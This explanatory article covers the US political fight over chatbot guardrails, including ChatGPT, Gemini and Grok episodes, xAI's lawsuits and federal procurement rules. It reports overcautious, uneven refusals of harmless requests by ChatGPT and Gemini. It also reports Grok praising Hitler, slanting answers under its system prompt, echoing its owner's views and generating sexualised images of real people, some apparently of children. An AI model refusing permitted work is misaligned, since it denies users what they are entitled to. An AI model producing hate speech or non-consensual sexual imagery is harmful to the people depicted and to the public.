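# AI guardrails as censorship: the political fight over restricted chatbots

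## What are chatbot guardrails, and why did critics call them censorship?

Chatbot guardrails are the limits that AI companies place on what their chatbots say and on what customers may do with them. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Without limits, such a model will produce slurs, falsehoods and dangerous instructions as well as harmless text, so the big developers all set some. Since late 2022, Elon Musk, US conservatives and then the Trump administration have described some of these limits as political bias or censorship. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google have admitted to several of the failures that prompted the complaints, but have denied that they meant to favour anyone.

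The word "guardrail" comes from the barriers on motorways and cliff roads. Those barriers are solid, and when one fails, people can usually see where. In dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), staff at the digital agency debated whether the comparison gives clients a false sense of security. The word also makes restrictions on chatbots sound reasonable, since hardly anyone objects to a barrier on a cliff road.

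Engineers use the term "guardrail" more narrowly than most people. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail as a filter that acts after the model has answered. The model M turns a prompt x into an answer M(x), and the user receives G(M(x)), where the guardrail G lets through answers the policy scores as 1 and suppresses those it scores as 0. *AI Ethics by Design* (2024) describes the term as "popularized recently" for software that filters an LLM's inputs and outputs. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) more broadly counts "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" as guardrails, which could include human oversight and the choice of training data. The broad sense suits the political dispute better, because critics have complained about much more than filters.

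In politics, "guardrails" has often meant government rules about AI. When the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum in October 2024, the New York Times reported in its headline that the memorandum outlined "Guardrails" for AI tools. The Washington Post reported in its headline that the White House had ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use more AI. The blog post *Contrasting headlines on AI* (2024) pointed out the difference. Research on how the press and politicians use the word is hard to find. The closest is Sarah Ciston's *Generating the Language of AI Harms* (2026), which examines the guardrails themselves, starting from stock phrases such as "As an AI model, I cannot…". Ciston calls these the "invisible edges" of the systems and argues that they shape which topics a conversation can reach.

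### Four places to put a limit

In February 2023 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump. ChatGPT declined, then wrote one about Joe Biden. The same request can run into a limit at four points, with very different results.

Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a company teaches the model how to behave. OpenAI described its version in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) and compared the process to training a dog. Human reviewers rate sample answers under written guidelines, some specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some loose ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). The model then generalises from those ratings to requests that no reviewer ever saw. So a model might decline the Trump poem although no guideline mentions Trump. It might also write both poems but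 make one warm and the other grudging, and a user who asked for only one would have no way to notice the slant.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the chatbot before the user types anything. The operator can change it without retraining the model. If it said "do not praise or attack living politicians", the model would probably refuse to write either poem. Real instructions tend to be vaguer. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) gives examples such as telling a model to be caring, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful or biased content. Those instructions don't specify whether a poem praising Trump counts as biased.

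A content filter is separate software that checks users' prompts or the chatbot's replies and blocks some of them. Llama Guard, one such filter, sorts both into risk categories that include violence, hate speech and misinformation, according to *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (2024). A filter may block an acceptable reply, such as a poem, after the chatbot has written it.

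An acceptable use policy is a contract that sets out what customers may do with a company's model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists the enforcement of usage policies among guardrails. Suppose a company's terms forbid campaign material, but its chatbot writes a campaign poem and a campaign worker prints it on ten thousand leaflets. The company can close the account for breaking its terms even though the chatbot never refused the request.

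People use "guardrails" for limits that come from system prompts, contracts and post-training, and from outside it is often impossible to tell which of them shaped a given answer. The difference matters for blame. Someone chose the limits in a system prompt or contract, but a habit the model picked up in post-training may be either a deliberate choice or something nobody at the company wanted or even knew about.

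### Two meanings of censorship

Censorship, in the strict sense, is government suppression of speech, and in the United States the First Amendment forbids most of it. People also use the word when a private company restricts what its own product will say. The First Amendment does not forbid this, and a company can usually defend it as its own editorial choice. The two overlap when officials pressure a company to restrict something. In much of the argument since 2022, people have shifted between these senses, sometimes within a single speech.

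The strongest version of the critics' case doesn't depend on government involvement. A few companies decide what a very widely used source of information will say, through training, instructions and filters that users cannot inspect. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, granted in early 2023 that people goading ChatGPT into rude remarks were mostly playing, but he asked in USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) what would happen if a chatbot replaced Google and Wikipedia as the place to look things up. Users can still find a page that a search engine ranks low, but a chatbot gives them a single answer with nothing to show what it left out.

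OpenAI conceded much of this at the time. It wrote that if it tried to decide every limit on its own, it would fail to meet its Charter commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". It proposed letting users adjust the chatbot's behaviour and letting the public help set the outer bounds.

A mathematical result also supports the critics. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string of text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so better engineering can't provide both guarantees. The proof doesn't show how often real guardrails fail, but it does mean that a company can't promise in general to withhold only what it should. The paper adds that withheld information may be what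 people need to recognise a danger or challenge a bad policy.

However, nobody has to use ChatGPT, and a company must choose some behaviour for its product. Denton agreed that no AI software can be politically neutral. If he is right, removing the guardrails would not produce a neutral chatbot, and the dispute is really about who chooses its behaviour and whether anyone else can see those choices. The stakes also depend on how much people rely on the answers. In 2023 a Semafor reporter judged ChatGPT's political bias about as consequential as a Magic 8 Ball, a judgment that looks wrong now. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of users at almost a billion in a reply to Musk, which Complex reported. Altman also wrote of "our guardrails" and the need to protect vulnerable users, and complained that Musk called ChatGPT too restrictive one day and too relaxed the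 next.

### ChatGPT and the Trump poem

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Altman complained on Twitter that users coaxed racist and sexist answers out of his tools and then took offence at them. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, replied on December 16: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." Fortune (2023) interpreted this as opposition to any filter that would clean up ChatGPT's responses, and TIME described Musk's target as the features meant to stop the chatbot from parroting racism and sexism. But Musk wrote about "training", which suggests he meant post-training more than filters.

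His equation fits a model that states something false because its makers found the truth politically awkward, but it fits refusals badly, since a chatbot that won't write a poem hasn't said anything false. Over the next few months, conservatives complained mostly about uneven refusals.

An article in National Review, a conservative magazine, set off the first wave of criticism. Its writer, Nate Hochman, had asked ChatGPT for a story in which Trump beat Biden and got a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited", Fox News reported. Tim Meads of the Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, got a glowing story about Biden winning a debate against Trump. When he swapped the names, ChatGPT told him it was "not appropriate" to depict one candidate's fictional victory over the other. The College Fix found the same pattern with gun control. ChatGPT wrote a poem in favour, but when asked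 for one against, it produced some verses about freedom and a statement that an AI system could not take sides. Others shared the chatbot's refusal to use a racial slur even to avert an imaginary nuclear apocalypse. The tweet about the Trump and Biden poems reached 29 million views within days, and Musk called it "a serious concern".

That February, Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* distinguished two accusations that had become confused. One was that OpenAI staff had deliberately installed "guardrails", the reporter's word for the refusals. The other, which researchers were already trying to measure, was that the answers ChatGPT did give leaned left on subjects such as affirmative action and transgender rights. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule or done any training specifically to avoid Trump, and that since soon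 after the launch its researchers had been logging "refusals" that should have been answers. Reviewers had marked down incendiary writing of every kind, and the internet is full of incendiary writing about Trump, so Semafor guessed that the model may have failed to distinguish him from that writing.

The refusals varied, which gives that guess some support. When the Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed the poem test on air, ChatGPT replied that it had no capacity for "opinions or feelings about any specific person", while in USA Today's version it declined "partisan, biased or political" content. The Daily Beast reported that some commentators told Ingraham they had had no such problem. A fixed block would more likely have given everyone the same wording. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reproduced the refusal in mid-April 2023 but found in early May that ChatGPT would write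 the Trump poem.

None of that clears OpenAI completely. The commentator Alexander Zubatov thought some of the disclaimers looked "hard coded", and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, alleged that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" a more neutral original to follow left-wing ideology. The College Fix's report of Domingos's charge included no evidence of intent. But some of the unevenness was probably deliberate in a milder way. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today that ChatGPT's training taught it to sidestep charged topics and to be careful about marginalised or vulnerable groups. A model trained this way will handle a joke about one group differently from a joke about another, and a conservative who calls this a political choice has a point.

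OpenAI published part of its reviewer guidelines on February 16, 2023. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) summarised them as saying that, on a touchy subject like racism, the chatbot should offer other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad". The guidelines also told reviewers not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It used the terms "defaults", "guidelines" and "bounds" throughout, but never "guardrails". The next day Musk tweeted that the world needed a "TruthGPT", and by the end of the month he was trying to recruit researchers for the company that would launch Grok.

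### Gemini's pictures

A year later, a case at Google fitted Musk's equation much better. In February 2024 the company let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people at all. An attempt to show diversity had produced false pictures of the past.

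Gemini reworded the user's request and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. According to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, the trouble seemed to start at the rewording, where Gemini's core instructions probably called for variety whenever a request involved people, though Google had not confirmed this. Tests at Brookings on OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, show that a similar step can turn a request for "a group of pedestrians" into one for "a diverse group of pedestrians" before any drawing starts. Companies rewrite prompts this way because image models learn from lopsided collections of pictures and reproduce the stereotypes in them, as Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained. The added variety is harmless in a picture of pedestrians but makes a picture of German soldiers in 1943 historically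 wrong.

Google switched off pictures of people and published an explanation by its senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) named two errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests that plainly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts as if they were sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. He used the words "tuning" and "cautious" but not "guardrails", and he did not publish the instructions.

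Google's account is believable, if only because no company would choose to illustrate the Wehrmacht that way. Google also conceded more than OpenAI had. The Trump refusal could be explained as an accident of training, whereas Google had set out to make its pictures show a range of people and produced false ones by doing so carelessly. Most people would say a lie requires intent, and by that standard the pictures were not lies. Still, they helped the critics, because a picture of a Black Nazi is easier to remember than an argument about reviewer guidelines.

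### Officials take up the charge

A year later, on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance brought up the pictures in a speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). Without naming Gemini, he recalled "AI image generators trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and that American infantrymen in the First World War were women. He said everyone could laugh about it now, but the lesson was that the administration would ensure that American AI systems were "free from ideological bias and never restrict our citizens' right to free speech".

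Vance's speech described censorship both by governments, which is the strict sense, and by companies. He criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act, said it was wrong to keep an adult from an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation", and accused hostile states of using AI to censor speech. He meant companies when he warned of "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts". His argument did not use the word "guardrails". His promise about how private chatbots would speak is odd under the strict sense, because a government that guarantees this has taken on some power over their speech. The July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" would soon test that promise.

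In Congress, the charge took a more careful form. On March 13, 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The committee lists the letters as requests for information on "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies". Jordan wanted all the companies' communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, to find out how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" them, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. A week earlier, the committee had subpoenaed Alphabet, Google's parent, about an alleged censorship campaign with the same administration. If officials had forced a company to restrict its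 chatbot, that would be censorship in the strict sense and a constitutional matter. The letters sought evidence of such coercion but did not show that any existed.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the word "censorship" most broadly. On June 3, 2025, he announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example of such censorship. The renamed centre still tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with the companies. None of the six duties in the announcement concerns how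 an American chatbot answers political questions.

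## What happened when Grok was sold as having fewer guardrails?

By the time Vance and Lutnick began alleging censorship, Musk had been selling an alternative for more than a year. His company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, launched the chatbot Grok on November 3, 2023. *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Journalists shortened this to "fewer guardrails", but xAI didn't use the word "guardrails" or explain "spicy". It also kept two limits, saying that it wanted to empower users "subject to the law" and would work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

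Musk advertised the approach by sharing a screenshot of Grok's reply to a question about making cocaine. He pointed out that anyone could find the same information with a web search. That is a fair argument against many refusals, since withholding a fact protects nobody if it is easy to look up. But the argument applies only to information that already exists, and that limit became important two years later.

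Tech Newsday's *Musk Launches AI chatbot Grok* reported, alongside the line about spicy questions, that Musk also wanted "a maximum truth-seeking AI". In 2022 he had equated "woke" training with lying, so in his view a chatbot with fewer restrictions would also be more truthful.

But fewer restrictions don't make a chatbot more truthful. If a chatbot stops refusing to discuss whether a vaccine causes some illness, the user gets an answer, but whether it is true depends on what the model learned from its training text and perhaps on how the user worded the question. xAI warned that Grok could "still generate false or contradictory information". Making a model more accurate takes more training and more instructions, which are also guardrails in the broad sense. Musk's reasoning does hold for cases like Gemini's pictures, where the guardrail caused the falsehood.

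### Too woke for its own audience

Musk's admirers were the first to complain about Grok's politics. In December 2023 xAI opened the chatbot to paying subscribers on X, who found that it gave progressive answers on subjects such as transgender identity. The psychologist Jordan Peterson said it was nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk blamed the training text, writing that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", and promised to move Grok closer to political neutrality.

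That explanation complicated Musk's criticism of OpenAI. If a model could pick up progressive answers from the internet alone, some of ChatGPT's slant might have come from there too, rather than from anything OpenAI imposed. And to change Grok's answers, xAI would have to train it towards the ones its owner thought right, which is what Musk had accused OpenAI of doing with ChatGPT.

In February 2025 Musk presented Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking", even when the truth was politically incorrect. Within days users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Conservatives had suspected OpenAI of using this kind of political guardrail to protect named people, but in Grok's case users could read it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a recent hire from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone and had not yet absorbed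 xAI's culture. xAI removed the line. Babuschkin's explanation may well be true, but it means one employee could change what Grok told millions of people about Trump and Musk.

xAI added another limit that same week and kept it. Grok had named Trump when users asked who in America deserved the death penalty, so the company instructed it to reply that, as an AI, it was not allowed to make that choice. Babuschkin called the original answer a terrible failure. Few people would object to the fix, but the new reply was the same sort of stock refusal that Grok's launch had mocked.

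In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. This time it promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing its prompts, which lawyers were later able to quote. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the prompts, since OpenAI and Google had released much less about their own instructions at the time of the Trump poem and the Gemini pictures.

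### The posts of July 2025

In June 2025 Musk objected to Grok's answer that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called the claim false, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the chatbot's published system prompt gained instructions not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated" and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased.

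On July 8 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and drew attention to people's Jewish surnames (Woodruff, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*). xAI deleted posts, removed the "politically incorrect" line and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it, which sounds like a content filter. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", or in other words, that it had refused too little.

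xAI apologised on July 12 and gave a fuller account. It said that the underlying language model was not at fault. An update had brought back old instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and they had stayed active for about sixteen hours. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. When the post was extremist, Grok matched it.

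This account is plausible and fits what Musk had said about compliance. It doesn't fully explain why xAI first deleted a different line, which it had added over the weekend, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. None of the instructions xAI disclosed told Grok to praise Hitler. Under them, Grok became less polite and also made false claims, even though the published prompt still required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated.

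xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts, and it raised a different doubt about truth-seeking. Users noticed that when asked for its opinion on subjects such as immigration or the war in Gaza, Grok sometimes searched for Musk's statements before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's. The company then instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

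In 2026 Musk was still claiming that Grok was the only "non-woke" chatbot. That April xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called such systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". xAI said it had developed Grok "to answer only evidence and reason, without regard to political correctness", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), and accused the state of trying to embed its own views in AI. That accusation is a claim of censorship in the strict sense, and a court can test it. The description of Grok is harder to reconcile with the record, because xAI had spent two years rewriting Grok's instructions to get the political answers it wanted or to stop unwanted ones.

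### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users applied the tools to photographs of real people, mostly women, and Grok posted sexualised versions publicly on X, including some that appeared to show children.

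The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023 over earlier research. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the group estimated Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. That is 190 sexualised images a minute.

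About 65% of the 20,000 sampled images must have counted as sexualised, and a sample that large leaves very little sampling error in the estimate of 3 million. The figure for children rests on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could put it off by a fifth in either direction. The larger figure depends more on what was counted. The group included people in swimwear and underwear and did not examine users' prompts, so the 3 million is not a count of images made without consent. A New York Times analysis that looked only for sexualised images of women gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million over nine days.

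Musk's defence of the cocaine answer, that the information was already online, doesn't apply to a sexualised picture of a particular schoolteacher, which didn't exist until Grok made it. On X, Grok also published such pictures, often in a reply under the woman's own photograph.

xAI's first response, in early January, was to stop non-paying users on X from generating or editing images. This limited who could use the tool but not what it would produce. Downing Street said the change had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, and Virginia's lawyers later made much the same point. On January 14 X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) also reported a promise to block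 such edits by location, in places where they were illegal. These were real guardrails, a content restriction and a geographical one, though the company called them "technological measures".

### "Any excuse for censorship"

By then, British ministers had raised the possibility of blocking X. Musk said the UK government wanted "any excuse for censorship". He was responding to a user who had asked why ministers weren't going after other AI tools that could make similar pictures.

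This complaint has some merit. Unlike the complaints about ChatGPT, it concerned state power over speech. A government that shuts down X silences millions of people who never used the image tool, many of whom use X to criticise that government. Selective enforcement would also be a reason for suspicion.

The rules at issue protected an identifiable person from a sexual image she had not agreed to, whatever anyone's politics. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the issue was violence against women and girls, not free speech. Child sexual abuse material is also illegal in the United States, and the First Amendment does not protect it. There was a reason to single out X, since few rival tools automatically posted their output to an attached social network with hundreds of millions of users. The censorship charge therefore has some force against a ban on X, but very little against a demand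 that Grok stop making the pictures.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10 and 11. Malaysia restored access later in the month, after X had added its limits, and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue. Ofcom welcomed the limits X introduced on January 14 but said its investigation would continue.

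Many Grok users thought the company had given in. They complained on X and Reddit that the image tool now blocked adult pictures of invented characters and even innocent requests, and that Grok had become as censored as its rivals. Some of this blocking was inevitable, because a filter can't detect whether the person in a photograph consented, or always detect whether that person exists. A filter strict enough to stop most of the abuse will also stop some harmless pictures.

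xAI made a narrower version of the free-speech argument in court. On July 27, 2026, it sued Minnesota over the first state law to ban "nudification" technology, meaning tools that make fake nude images of real people. It accepted that the state could ban the distribution of such images without consent. Its objection, ABC News reported, was that the law reached images the subject had agreed to or even made, defined intimate body parts too broadly, and imposed $500,000 per violation with no protection for companies that tried in good faith to comply. Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, quoted the company's phrase for it, an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, replied that there were plenty of worthy debates to have about AI policy and that this was not one of them.

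The point about consent is serious, and Ellison's reply doesn't answer it. The trial court didn't settle it either. It refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law by October 2.

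### The states sue

Meanwhile, American officials of both parties had started asking for more guardrails. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI that it had designed some of Grok's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, a Republican, said, "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails." Attorneys general from Utah, Idaho and Kansas joined him.

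On November 23, 2026, two Democrats, Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, filed separate suits against SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleged that the companies had removed protections common in the industry because Grok was trailing its rivals, and had designed its "spicy mode" to make nude images. Its lawyers wrote, in a passage that Rankin quoted, that the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". OpenAI had defended itself in 2023 by calling ChatGPT's biases bugs, not features, and the states were trying to keep Musk's companies from using the same defense.

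Both states sued under consumer protection law, so much of their case is about what the companies told the public, including a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and the assurances of January 14. Virginia alleges that users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website after those assurances. A company that openly sold a chatbot without safeguards would be harder to sue for deception, though Oregon also alleges that the companies hid known risks and acted unconscionably.

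Virginia's stronger evidence is the published system prompt, because the company chose those instructions. According to the suit, the prompt told Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage, and placed few restrictions on sexual content. The suit also cited the launch promise about "spicy questions", which shows how xAI marketed Grok in 2023 but is weak evidence about an image tool that came two years later. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reported that Virginia even treated the "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew what Grok could produce, but that inference is a stretch.

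According to Silverman, Oregon's suit alleges that Grok lacked protections including filters on prompts and outputs, outside evaluations, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. The state also pointed to a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national CyberTipline, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise could reflect more abuse, more diligent reporting or both. A less ambiguous allegation is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since 2025 were initially usable, because the others lacked information investigators needed.

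SpaceX Super Intelligence called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had broken its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards, and said it had acted promptly to tighten them. It also said that classifiers, a form of content filter, now screen every prompt and check every image. That may be true as of November 2026, but it doesn't answer what Oregon alleges about the launch. The company had marketed Grok as answering requests that other chatbots refused, but its statement described protections "designed to refuse" and did not mention free speech or censorship.

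New Mexico sued on December 1 and named Musk himself as a defendant. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the 83-page complaint alleges Grok produced child sexual abuse material and intimate images of New Mexicans without their consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state says there were dozens of such images, of adults and children, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies. The state's announcement doesn't date those warnings. If they came before the December 2025 release, they would be much stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a marketing slogan about spicy questions.

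## What has the US government demanded in the name of neutral AI?

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler on X, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order limits only which large language models federal agencies may buy, so it is much narrower than Vance's promise in Paris that American AI systems would be free from ideological bias. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

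The word "woke" appears only in the order's title. The text targets diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a name for efforts to bring in under-represented groups and treat them fairly. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and listed what he meant by it, but the list mixes falsehoods with subjects a model might discuss. One item, "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", is a kind of falsehood that hardly anyone would defend. Another is the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately explains what psychologists have found about unconscious bias has incorporated the concept, but the order doesn't make clear whether that counts as DEI.

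Trump gave three examples and named no company. In the first, a model, recognisably Gemini, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. He blamed its training, but the more likely cause was instructions much like a system prompt. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. This unevenness could come from post-training, a system prompt or a content filter. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This was a moral opinion that most people would find absurd, not a blocked request or a factual error, and it was probably a result of post-training.

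The order sets two requirements for LLMs, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles. Under "truth-seeking", an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

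That exception weakens the rule considerably, because a vendor can keep a slant if it discloses it. The order lets vendors disclose it through a system prompt, specifications or test results, without handing over the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. If ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump was an accident of training, as OpenAI maintained, it would not have broken the rule.

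The order demands neutrality but names only one ideology, which invites suspicion, though the words "such as" allow it to cover others. Read literally, the rule would also apply to the line in Grok's system prompt that shielded Musk and Trump, unless xAI showed that users could readily see it. It is unclear whether this administration would enforce the rule that way.

In the order, Trump wrote of "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models. The word "agendas" suggests that somebody put them there on purpose. He did not use the words "guardrails" or "censorship."

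### From principles to paperwork

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, 120 days to tell agencies how to apply it. OMB's director issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), three weeks late, on December 11, 2025. The memo repeated both principles but left "such as DEI" out of the second. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report AI answers that broke the principles.

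Agencies must now request four basic items when they buy an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product and what risks it found
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

A large developer would already have most of these on its website. An agency that wants more can ask which kinds of output the vendor restricts through content moderation and "safety filters". It can also ask for system prompts, any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test was paired prompts, which involves sending a model matching requests from opposite political sides and comparing the answers.

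Vought also wrote of "controls or safeguards", but like Trump he never used the word "guardrails". He didn't tell vendors to remove any, either. This is mild for a policy against "woke AI", and the disclosures address one of the better complaints about ChatGPT in 2023, that nobody outside the company could see how it had set the limits. But they go to government buyers, and most of the public will never see the more detailed ones.

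The obvious criticism is that vendors assess themselves. They write the documents, choose the bias tests, run them and report the scores, and the memo sets no pass mark. A company that wanted a good result could pick topics its model already handles well. Vought told agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a problem, but someone has to find the problem first. Staff are more likely to notice and report a ridiculous answer than a consistent slant, because each employee sees only a few answers and rarely asks the same question from both sides.

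The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB extends it.

### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, that went much further than Vought had. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". It would also have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

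Vought had wanted vendors to disclose their limits, but GSA proposed to make them switch some off. The draft said vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban would have covered acceptable use policies, content filters and probably system prompts, but not refusals that a model had learned in post-training. An agency and a vendor could have had a long dispute over which of these had caused a particular refusal.

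The same draft used the word "guardrails" approvingly, requiring vendors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affected lawful use or the quality of answers. GSA seems to have considered a limit a guardrail when it protected the government and a discretionary policy when it hindered the government.

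The March draft required only "commercial efforts" toward neutrality, but it restored DEI as the example of a dogma and left out the order's exception for judgments that users can see. To address the problem of vendors assessing themselves, it let the government test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal. Secret tests are harder to game, but they also make it harder for a vendor to dispute a bad score.

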